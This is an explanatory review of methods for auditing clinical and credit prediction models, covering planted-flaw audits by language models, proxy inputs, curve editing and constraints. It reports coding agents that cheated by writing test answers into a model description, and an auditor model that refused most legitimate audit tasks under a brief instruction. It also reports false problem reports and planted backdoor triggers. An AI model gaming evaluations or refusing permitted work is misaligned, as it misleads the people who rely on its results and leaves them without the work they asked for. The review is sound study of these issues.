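A rule can make medical sense and still be inaccurate. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues learned rules that predict unplanned hospital visits from symptoms that 214 patients had entered in an app (*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, 2024). Two oncologists, both among the paper's authors, judged six of the seven rules reasonable and useful. But when the researchers learned rules in the same way from 85% of the entries and tested them on other patients, 122 of the 128 alarms were false. Many false alarms were expected, because the researchers had deliberately made the rules sensitive, on the grounds that missing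 an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. Still, the oncologists' approval gave little indication of how often the rules would be wrong.

The same study suggests that experts are better at judging rules than at writing them. Before any rules were learned, an expert had listed combinations of symptoms that should signal trouble, such as fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough. None of these combinations matched a recorded emergency. The oncologists could still improve the learned rules, for example by suggesting a blood test for infection before raising an alarm.

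Odd associations can be harmless or true. One of the apartment models gave a negative weight to total rooms, as if an extra room made an apartment cheaper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that the weight compensated for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms, and that participants might have mistaken it for an error. The link between asthma and survival was real in the pneumonia records, but the rule was still dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

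Reviewers only have time to judge a limited number of rules. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive care warning system that began with 3,198 rules, which an algorithm cut to 389 before clinicians helped to choose among them. At 20 seconds per rule, reviewing 389 takes a little over two hours, and reviewing all 3,198 takes almost 18. Like the rule searches described earlier, this kind of cut can drop a dangerous rule about a small group.

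An auditor can make better use of the time by asking clinicians to estimate the risks before they see the model, as Gennatas and colleagues did. The third apartment experiment somewhat supports this order. It also helps to reserve part of the review for the model's most important inputs, however sensible they look, and to ask the people who keep the records when each value was entered and what a missing value means. Asking these questions would have exposed the problem with the oxygen ratio in the intensive care data, even if every clinician had agreed with the model.

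## How well do audits find flaws that were planted on purpose?

Audits that query a model directly can find nearly all large flaws, at least when the auditor knows what kinds to look for. In a November 2026 test on stroke models, a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits using only the stroke models' predictions. It was much worse at recognising a sound model, listing at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Many of the problems it reported were trivial or did not exist.

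### Why plant a flaw?

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real model. The pneumonia team, for example, could not count what its rules had missed. Published audits therefore report the errors they found but not the ones nobody knows about. When researchers plant a flaw, they know what an audit should find and can count the misses. They also need models without a planted flaw, because an auditor that called everything suspicious would find every planted flaw.

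*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) was an early test with planted flaws. Attribution methods revealed that a model relied on an irrelevant background, but they could not conclusively distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones.

A planted flaw can also show whether an audit failed because the explanation lacked the information or because the reader missed it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) recreated the artefact at age 38 from the experiment with data scientists described earlier, and asked online workers whether a model's training data contained it. Workers who saw the output of an additive model were right 64% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only predictions. A program trained on the same additive-model output was right every time once it had 100 cases to look at. The workers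 had therefore missed information that was in the output, which is one reason to try a machine as the reader.

### The stroke study

Liu and Yang used the records of 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial. On the earlier patients, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network to predict death within six months, and trained the same four again to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models by adding a function δ to the log-odds:

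f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Each of the 24 copies had one flaw:

- **Under-predicted subgroup:** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half of their visual field. This lowers a risk of 21.5%, the death rate among the later patients, to 9%.
- **Reversed risk factor:** δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8, δ subtracts 1.6, so drowsiness now lowers them by 0.8.
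- **Implausible step:** δ is +1 or −1 above a cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could write short programs that ran a model on invented patients and returned its log-odds, but it could not see the model's internals or any patient records. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 programs.

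Each reply had to contain a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first audit. For example, a subgroup counted as found only if at least half of all patients in the reported and planted groups combined belonged to both, and the reported shift was −0.5 or lower.

### Which flaws did it find?

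| Planted flaw | Audits in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

All 18 audits of flawed neural networks succeeded. The three misses were all on one logistic regression, in which a visuospatial disorder lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. This was the smallest reversal, from +0.29 to −0.29. The auditor found the next smallest, which reversed an effect of 0.44. The asthma term in the earlier example, −0.4, is between these two in size, so it is unclear whether this auditor would catch it.

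The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models rather than 72 audits. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

All three audits found the reversed effect of unconsciousness, even though this flaw changed the predictions for only 1% of the training patients. An auditor that creates artificial patients can switch each input on and off, however rare it is in the records. Rare combinations of inputs are harder to check because there are so many of them. The study did not test any rare combinations, and its smallest planted subgroup held 6% of the patients.

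The script in the last column also used only queries. It searched combinations of up to three conditions, checked the direction of each established risk factor, and looked for steps. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw they had planted, and they gave it the list of ten factors from which they had chosen which to reverse. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. The script's perfect score shows that a language model is unnecessary once someone knows exactly what to look for, but it is not evidence about flaws that nobody thought of when writing the script.

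The same doubt applies to the language model. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for exactly the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted. The 96% is therefore a detection rate for kinds of flaw the model was told to look for. The angina diagnosis that revealed the outcome in the heart attack models is not one of those three kinds.

Knowing what to look for made a difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend image classifiers, some of which relied on a planted visual signal. People who did not know about the signal failed to reject the flawed models conclusively with any of three kinds of explanation. One of the three helped people who did know. The study tested people looking at images, so the result may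 not apply to a language model querying a table-based model, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 96% would hold with a vaguer prompt.

### How good were its surrogates?

Liu and Yang compared GPT-6 Astra's formulas with a conventional 42-term additive surrogate that they fitted themselves. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity, measured by R² on the later patients.

| Audited model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², conventional surrogate | Average error of GPT-6 Astra's surrogate, in log-odds |
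|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 |

The neural networks were the hardest to imitate. With an average error of 0.27, the formula might estimate a patient's risk at 8% or 13% when the network estimates it at 10%.

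The formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms. Many terms were hinges of the form max(x − k, 0), which stay at zero up to a threshold k and then rise in a straight line. Hinges for the same input, such as age, add up to a single curve, so a person could plot a typical formula as 25 curves, one per input, and about 25 surfaces for pairs of inputs. The 2015 pneumonia model was about the same size, with 56 terms. A person could read such a formula with some patience, though Liu and Yang say a clinician could not take it in at a glance.

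### How many of the reported problems were real?

Over the 96 audits, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model, and 60% of those failed the check, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than the threshold of 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
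| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by construction. GPT-6 Astra listed these steps one after another, and their median size was 0.15. It reported about 20 problems per audit for these two kinds of model, compared with 4 for the neural networks. The 60% therefore mainly reflects tree-based models, and most of the failed reports were accurate but unimportant. However, Liu and Yang devised the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, and set no minimum size for an effect to count as present.

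Reports that a risk factor pointed the wrong way, the kind most like the asthma rule, were the least reliable. Of the 113 that could be checked, only 22 passed, and at least 21 of those described planted reversals. Of the 91 that failed, 29 were true for some patients, but the program could find nothing that matched the other 62. Reports of reversals that had not been planted were therefore almost always wrong about the model's average behaviour.

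The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But clean models usually got a list too, and the top problem passed the check in 6 audits and was missing from the model in 11. An auditor who rejected every model with a problem on its list would reject nearly all the clean ones. It makes more sense to have a program test each reported problem on the model before a person reads the list. The test requires no outcome data. Some problems that pass in a "clean" model may be real, since Liu and Yang trained these models on real patients and did not know all the models' errors.

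### Did the surprising relationships hold in later patients?

GPT-6 Astra also flagged some relationships in the clean models as unexpected. Liu and Yang tested these on 7,578 patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the stated direction after adjustment for all 25 inputs and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Source | Relationships proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed on the training data |
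|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The regression scan is a program that ranks candidate relationships by their statistical strength in the training data. The unfiltered rates of 28% for the scan and 11% for GPT-6 Astra aren't a fair comparison, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates, while GPT-6 Astra's combined everything from 24 audits. Once both lists had been filtered on the training data, they did about equally well. The scan had already found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships that held on GPT-6 Astra's filtered list, so the language model added little that was new.

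Most of the odd patterns in these models were therefore probably noise, or too weak to confirm with 7,578 patients. An auditor who finds a small, surprising effect should suspect overfitting first. But passing this test doesn't necessarily make a relationship safe to act on, since the link between asthma and survival would probably have passed too.

### Flaws that the network learned for itself

In the stroke study, the flaw was added to a finished model and had sharp boundaries. A network that learns a flaw from bad data may blur it. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They lowered the recorded risk of death by 3.0 on the log-odds scale for women farmers over 65, who were about 4% of the patients. This imitated deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. A network trained on these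 records gave the women log-odds of death 1.6 lower than a network trained on correct records did, so it had learned about half of the distortion.

GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six audits where it could run calculations, three with access to the weights and three without. It raised one false alarm in six audits of the unbiased network. A script that searched exhaustively found the group in less than a second, though it put the age limit at 70.

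The same study tested whether seeing the weights helps. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights printed in its prompt but could not run calculations, it recovered every planted relationship from networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered a planted interaction in only one of three attempts. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when it could run calculations but had only the network's predictions, without the weights. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) similarly found that language models reconstruct hidden systems better when they choose their own queries.

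GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when given a one-sentence system instruction, often arguing that the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none, so a failed audit may be due more to the instructions than to the auditor. Separately, three networks trained on resamples of the same simulated patients shared some interactions that were not in the formula used to generate the data. Agreement between retrained models can therefore come from the way networks learn, although earlier sections treated it as some evidence that a pattern is in the data.

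### Healthy networks and unplanned flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. A written protocol had four rules for sending a request to a physicist instead of to automated planning. In some training sets, requests broke one rule only when they also broke another, so the network could learn to ignore the first. Other networks learned a threshold 3 gray (a unit of radiation dose) too lenient, or a hidden trigger that let certain requests through.

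Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the weights without any tools. It identified all 12 ignored rules and all three shifted thresholds, but only one of the three triggers. Simple statistics on the weights, chosen by people who knew the types of flaw, found the same ignored rules and thresholds.

The auditing model had more trouble with five healthy networks. It cleared two without prompting and a third only when the researchers demanded an answer, describing that verdict as tentative. It raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Technical interruptions affected several of these audits, so the result may understate what the auditing model could do. Still, two clear answers out of five are not enough for a hospital, which mostly wants to know whether a network is safe to use.

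The study's pilot networks also had an unintended flaw. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in all four networks but missed the unintended one every time. The pilot audits would have had a perfect score if the researchers had counted only planted flaws.

The researchers could detect the extra flaw because they had a complete protocol to test against. They ran all 21 networks of the main study through about 400,000 requests each, which took 0.4 seconds in total and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. A pneumonia model can't be tested this way because nobody can write down the correct risk for every patient.

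### Language models as readers of additive models

An auditor can also use a language model to examine an interpretable model. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried this in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, using GPT-4 and an explainable boosting machine fitted to the pneumonia records. They turned each of the boosting machine's curves into a list of intervals and values, gave GPT-4 one list at a time, and then asked it to rank the surprises.

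GPT-4 usefully flagged a drop in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and gave sparse data or more aggressive treatment as possible reasons. It also flagged the fall in risk as blood pressure rose, because it associated high blood pressure with danger. That pattern is sensible, since low blood pressure is the more urgent warning sign in pneumonia. The published list of the six most surprising inputs does not include asthma, although the 2015 additive model had shown its association with lower risk in the same records. This is one answer to one prompt, from a model that is now old, but the omission matters because asthma is the closest thing these records have to a known flaw.

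A language model may also repeat material from its training data. When Lengerich and colleagues described the task to the older GPT-3.5 without giving it a model to interpret, it made up five surprising findings, including lower mortality among smokers. GPT-4 responded that it had nothing to interpret.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested GPT-4 by reversing curves. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival and called the result counterintuitive. It also read 64 of 75 values correctly from curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. The reversed curve is a planted flaw, but there were only a few such examples, and GPT-4 was shown the altered curve directly, whereas the auditor in the stroke study had to find the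 flaw first.

Language models can now design the interpretable models as well. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents repeatedly rewrote a model's program to make it accurate and easy for a language model to read. The researchers measured readability by showing a language model the printed description of a fitted model and asking questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. On questions the agents had not seen, the explainable boosting machine scored 49% and one of the new additive models scored 69%. Some agents cheated by writing the answers to the practice questions into the description.

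Even some transparent designs report a single slope for an input while the model predicts with a more complicated curve. An audit that relies on this description could miss a dip in predicted risk at one blood pressure. An auditor should treat the description as a surrogate and test it against the model.

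## What can be done once an implausible association is found?

Developers can change the training data and retrain the model, edit the model directly, or make it predict something else. Editing is easiest in an additive model, where an expert can flatten or redraw the curve that contains the implausible association. Deleting the input often fails because the model learns the same effect from a related input. These repairs mostly address associations that someone has already found, so some researchers prefer to use an interpretable model from the start rather than repair a network.

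### Three repairs for the 1990s network

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to stop the pneumonia network from treating asthma as protective: delete the asthma input, retrain without the asthmatic patients, or change those patients' recorded outcomes. A larger version of the earlier hospital example shows what each repair would do. The hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients. It gives intensive care to all 1,000 who have asthma, and 6% of them die, but 20% would die without that care. Of the other 9,000 patients, 11% die.

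Retraining without the asthmatic patients removes the misleading records, so the new model predicts a risk of about 11% for an asthmatic patient. That is safer than 6% but still far below 20%. The developers also have to drop the asthma column. If every remaining patient has a 0 there, the prediction errors don't change the weights attached to it during training, so those weights can keep their random starting values. Entering a 1 for a new patient would then change the prediction arbitrarily.

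It is also important to retrain the network from scratch after deleting examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two quicker ways to remove the effect of deleted examples from a trained network, and the unwanted correlation remained after both. One method continues training on the remaining data, and the other estimates how much the deleted examples had influenced the network.

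Changing the outcomes would mean recording a death for every asthmatic patient. The network would then rate them all as high-risk, and the hospital would admit them, as its doctors already did. But the network would no longer be predicting the risk of death. In the example, the average predicted risk would rise from 10.5% to 19.9%, although no more patients had died. Caruana and colleagues call this an unfortunate confounding of care with death.

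All three repairs deal only with a known problem. They would have left any unnoticed links with chest pain or heart disease in place, and the team rejected the network because it might contain such unseen problems.

### Why deleting an input can fail

Suppose the hospital's records also show who has an inhaler. Of the 1,000 asthmatic patients, 900 have one, as do 100 of the other patients. The inhaler itself has no effect on the risk of death. The table shows a model's predictions before and after the developers delete asthma and retrain.

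| Patients | Number | Predicted risk with asthma in the model | Predicted risk after deleting asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler | 900 | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 100 | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| Inhaler, no asthma | 100 | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 8,900 | 11.0% | 10.9% |

The inhaler has become a proxy for asthma. Nine out of ten asthmatic patients still get a dangerously low prediction, and 100 patients without asthma now get one too. The problem is also harder to find, because the model no longer has an asthma term for a lung specialist to question.

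Several studies have found that removing an input can make a model rely more on others. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) used simulated data in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Refitting the model without sex did not change its predictions, because working hours carried the same information. In an example from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), removing one misleading input raised the weight on another from 2/3 to 1.

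Deleting both an input and its proxy may not be enough. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an income model trained on census data without marital status. Relationship status was a strong proxy for marital status. Removing relationship status and retraining the model weakened the link with marital status, but a new proxy appeared that combined three other inputs.

Before deleting an input, a developer can check for proxies by trying to predict it from the remaining inputs. Adler and colleagues measure how well it can be predicted with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in each group. In the hospital example, guessing that everyone with an inhaler has asthma is wrong for 10% of asthmatic patients and 1.1% of the others, a balanced error rate of 5.6%. Guessing "no asthma" for everyone is right for 90% of patients, but its balanced error rate is 50%. If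 the rate is far below 50%, deleting the input is unlikely to work.

Caruana recommends keeping inputs such as asthma, race and gender in the data and editing the model after training. In the example, inhaler use adds no predictive information once the model has the asthma column, so the whole misleading effect goes into the asthma term, where an editor can remove it. A hospital could do much the same with a network by entering "no asthma" for every new patient. This works only if training ties the effect to the asthma input, which may not happen if asthma and inhaler use nearly always occur together.

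In lending, keeping the input can create a legal problem. US law restricts the use of race or sex in credit decisions, so lenders typically build models without them and then delete any proxies they find. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes adjusting a proxy instead. For example, the length of a person's credit history is useful to a lender but also indicates age. Capping it at some number of years would hide which applicants are oldest while keeping some of the useful information.

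To find proxies, Sharma divides an input's values into ranges and looks for one in which an unusually large share of people belong to the protected group. The threshold for that share is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. With a fixed threshold of 95%, the test would miss most proxies for small groups. Once the test flags an input, a second model learns a correction to that input from the applicant's other inputs.

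Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, reports that adjusting the inputs gave better predictions than deleting them on synthetic and public data. But the test covers only one input at a time, so several inputs that each pass could still reveal a person's group when combined, as the three inputs in the census example did.

### Editing an additive model

An editor can remove the asthma term from the 2015 pneumonia model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the hospital example, removing the term gives everyone a predicted risk of 10.5%, which is still about half the risk asthmatic patients would face without intensive care. The model put their log-odds 0.66 below those of other patients, but the correct figure for deciding whom to send home is 0.70 above. The editor has to get that figure from outside this hospital's records.

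*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, which lets doctors edit curves without writing code. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other characteristics are common among the affected patients, and it records every edit so that users can explain or undo it.

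A physician and three other researchers used the program on a model of sepsis in 26,564 children. Predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. For rapid breathing, the team removed small dips but kept a plateau that a straight line would have erased. Many children with breathing rates on the plateau have mild lung conditions and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

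The team also edited the pneumonia model. It removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but predictions for two of the 28 affected patients in the sample changed from correct to incorrect. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

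Editing has since become a standard feature. *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, part of the documentation for InterpretML, the software behind explainable boosting machines, describes functions that remove a term, scale it or make it only rise or only fall. According to the documentation, since February 2024 the software has by default mixed in training steps that favour the most useful inputs. An auditor looking for bias should turn these steps off, because they can leave the curve for race misleadingly flat.

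Researchers outside medicine edit these models too. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) changes learned curves to match what engineers know about how the ground moves sideways in earthquakes. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) does something similar for a model that detects storm-cloud tops in satellite images.

*Editable XAI* (2026) presents a tool in which a person and an AI take turns editing a decision tree. One participant's own rules were 66% accurate, and four rounds of joint editing raised this to 74%. For medical rules, the AI's edits need supervision, because an AI that edits rules to fit old hospital records better could put the asthma rule back in.

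### How an edit can add a mistake

If an expert is wrong about a curve, as clinicians sometimes were in the intensive care study, editing the curve adds the expert's mistake to the model.

Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a loan model. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt-to-income ratio went from 0% to 3%, although one would expect more debt to make repayment less likely. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them removed it anyway, one to make the curve go in a single direction and the other to avoid penalising people without debt. Another was unwilling to change it without consulting finance experts.

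One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot rule out harmful or even malicious edits, and they call for guidelines and further study of how to audit edits. The accuracy display gives limited protection, because a drop in accuracy on old records could mean either that an editor removed a real but dangerous association or that they added a false belief.

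An editor should therefore write down the evidence for each change and have someone else review it. Estimates that several clinicians made without seeing the model are better evidence than one physician's reaction to a curve. The sepsis model needs particular care because it predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had sepsis. Like the ventilator model for children, it may have learned clinicians' habits that the reviewing doctor shares.

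### Monotonic constraints

Boosted-tree software applies monotonic constraints during training by rejecting any split that would make the predicted risk fall as an input gets worse. In an additive model, the developer can also correct a finished curve with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose three successive age groups, with 100, 100 and 300 patients, have values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their weighted average, 0.25.

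Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce the performance of models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies. He trained three kinds of boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets. The table gives the average change for each dataset. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an increase means worse predictions.

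| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Relative loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

Constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. Koklev concludes that they reduce performance most when a smaller dataset has many constrained inputs, but that conclusion depends heavily on the Polish data, where some of the 41 financial ratios may not have a one-way relationship with bankruptcy. In the bladder cancer study, constraints did not reduce accuracy, and the constrained model hardly used the reversed inputs.

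A constraint can fail for the same reason as deletion, because the model can use another input that carries the same information. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on the InterpretML project's GitHub page, Caruana gives the example of two copies of one input, only one of them constrained. The model satisfies the constraint on the first copy and uses the other to undo its effect. In the earlier example of asthma and inhalers, model C would satisfy a constraint that asthma must not lower the risk, because it gives asthma a weight of +0.4. But the inhaler has a weight of −1.0, so patients with both still get a low predicted risk. Abbas and colleagues left out inputs that combined tumour stage with other information because the model could have used them to bypass the constraints.

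A direction test cannot detect this because a constrained model passes it on the constrained inputs by construction. The auditor should instead use the subgroup comparison described earlier.

Because of this problem, the InterpretML team usually recommends correcting the curve after training. The learned effect then appears in the curve, and the developer can see what the correction removes. Garve objected that this only alters the output of a model that has learned something else. Other users wanted constraints during training because they expected better accuracy or worked under regulation. Caruana agreed that training with constraints is best when every input needs one. The team also recommends it when the relationship is certain to run in one direction, as in some physical systems. Correcting a single curve also leaves the pair terms unchanged, so a model with a pair term for age and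 cancer could still predict that risk falls with age for some patients.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Prediction under intervention, described earlier, changes the model's target to the patient's risk of dying with ordinary care. Unlike the other repairs, it can correct associations that nobody has noticed, as long as treatment caused them and the records describe that treatment well.

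The hospital in the example would need outside data for this. If a second hospital gave intensive care to only some asthmatic patients, developers could combine the two hospitals' data and include treatment as an input. They would then set treatment to "ordinary care" for every new patient. But if the second hospital reserved intensive care for its sickest asthmatic patients, the model would underestimate those patients' risk under ordinary care unless the records showed how ill they were.

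The outside evidence could also be a treatment effect from clinical trials. If trials showed that intensive care reduces an asthmatic patient's odds of death by a factor of 3.9, adding 1.37 to the model's asthma term, which is in log-odds, would raise the predicted risk of death from 6% to 20%.

### Should the readable model replace the network?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that explanations of black-box models can mislead and that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. If an auditor has fitted a readable model that predicts as well as the network, the hospital could follow this advice and use that model. Nobody would then have to work out whether a finding about the readable model also holds for the network.

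Readable models can learn misleading associations too, as they did in the pneumonia and bladder cancer studies. Their advantage is that people can see such errors and change them.

The main reply to Rudin is that networks and other complex models are sometimes more accurate. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including the explainable boosting machine, on 51 tabular datasets. The best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when the researchers tuned them and combined several versions. Foundation models did best on small datasets, and combinations of different kinds of model were the most accurate overall. A developer who wants the highest possible score will therefore often choose a model that nobody can read.

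However, the ranking uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another but not by how much. A lead of 400 points means a model should win about 91% of comparisons, but each win could be by a thousandth of a point of AUC.

The difference in AUC between readable and opaque models is often tiny on tabular medical data. In the heart attack survey of Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430 without the two leaking inputs, compared with 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would not matter. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. The choice of readable model still matters, since logistic regression clearly did worse than the additive models on the hospital readmission data.

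The accuracy gap could be larger on other tables than in these results. But even a real gap on test data can overstate the network's value, because some of the extra accuracy may come from associations that would be unsafe to act on. For tabular data, it makes sense to start with a readable model and switch to a network only if the network is still clearly better after both have had the same repairs.

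### What standards and regulators ask for

Reporting standards for medical models do not specifically require researchers to check the direction of each effect. Abbas and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, calls for measures of ranking and calibration, an explanation of the model, a transparent specification and an assessment of fairness. Their original model could have met all of these requirements while predicting lower risk for worse cancer. The checklist also calls for a description of any relevant treatments that patients received and how the researchers handled those treatments, which should at least prompt questions about confounding by treatment.

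US medical device law gives developers some reason to prefer readable models. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software does not count as a device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When a model counts as a device, editing it changes a regulated product. 2024 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration describes how manufacturers can get planned changes authorised in advance.

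Banks have used comparison models for longer. In 2011 guidance on model risk, US banking regulators described benchmarking, in which a bank compares a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models and investigates the differences. An outcome model can serve as a benchmark for a neural network, but matching predictions would not show that the two use the same inputs.

Lenders must also explain their decisions. US lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, and two participants in the study by Wang and colleagues said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this purpose. A user in the GitHub discussion points out that a U-shaped curve for debt could lead a lender to tell applicants that their debt was both too high and too low. Koklev notes that European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit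 decisions.

These rules encourage lenders to use curves that are easy to explain, but an explainable curve can still be wrong. Regulators have also given no concrete guidance on how strongly an input must be related to a protected group before it counts as a proxy, according to practitioners in interviews cited by Sharma. Each lender has to choose its own threshold, so an input that one lender deletes may remain in another's model.

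## Can this be done when the network reads images or text?

Interpretable models can audit a network that reads images or text, but only indirectly, because a rule about single pixels or words rarely means anything to a doctor. An auditor therefore needs a table of named facts about each case. These can come from hospital records, such as which scanner took an X-ray, or from people or other models that label what the image or text contains. An interpretable model fitted to this table can help to show that the network depends on the scanner, but it can't reveal dependence on anything that has no column in the table. There are good examples of this approach for medical images, but little evidence for language models.

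### Why pixels and words make poor rules

A hip X-ray shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 inputs. The rule "if pixel 40,112 is bright, predict a fracture" is easy to read but has no medical meaning, because that pixel shows bone in one picture and background in the next. The network traffic audit described earlier could use single bytes only because each file format fixes the meaning of a byte at a certain position.

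A single word is easier to interpret than a single pixel, but its meaning depends on context. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that look for stigmatising language in medical records. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims to brush their teeth" may be expressing doubt, but the word implies no doubt in a note about insurance claims. A rule that checks only for the word "claims" would treat both notes the same way.

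### The hip fracture study

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai in New York between 2008 and 2016. About 3% showed a fracture. They also had metadata on each case. Five variables described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was marked as a priority.

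The researchers took a network already trained on everyday photographs, condensed its output for each X-ray into ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. This detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same method distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00) and identified priority orders with an AUC of 0.79.

A logistic regression on the hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the AUC. Staff had presumably judged who was likely to have a fracture before the X-ray, and that judgement affected where and how quickly they sent the patient. The regression shows that these variables contain a shortcut for predicting fractures, but not that the image model used it.

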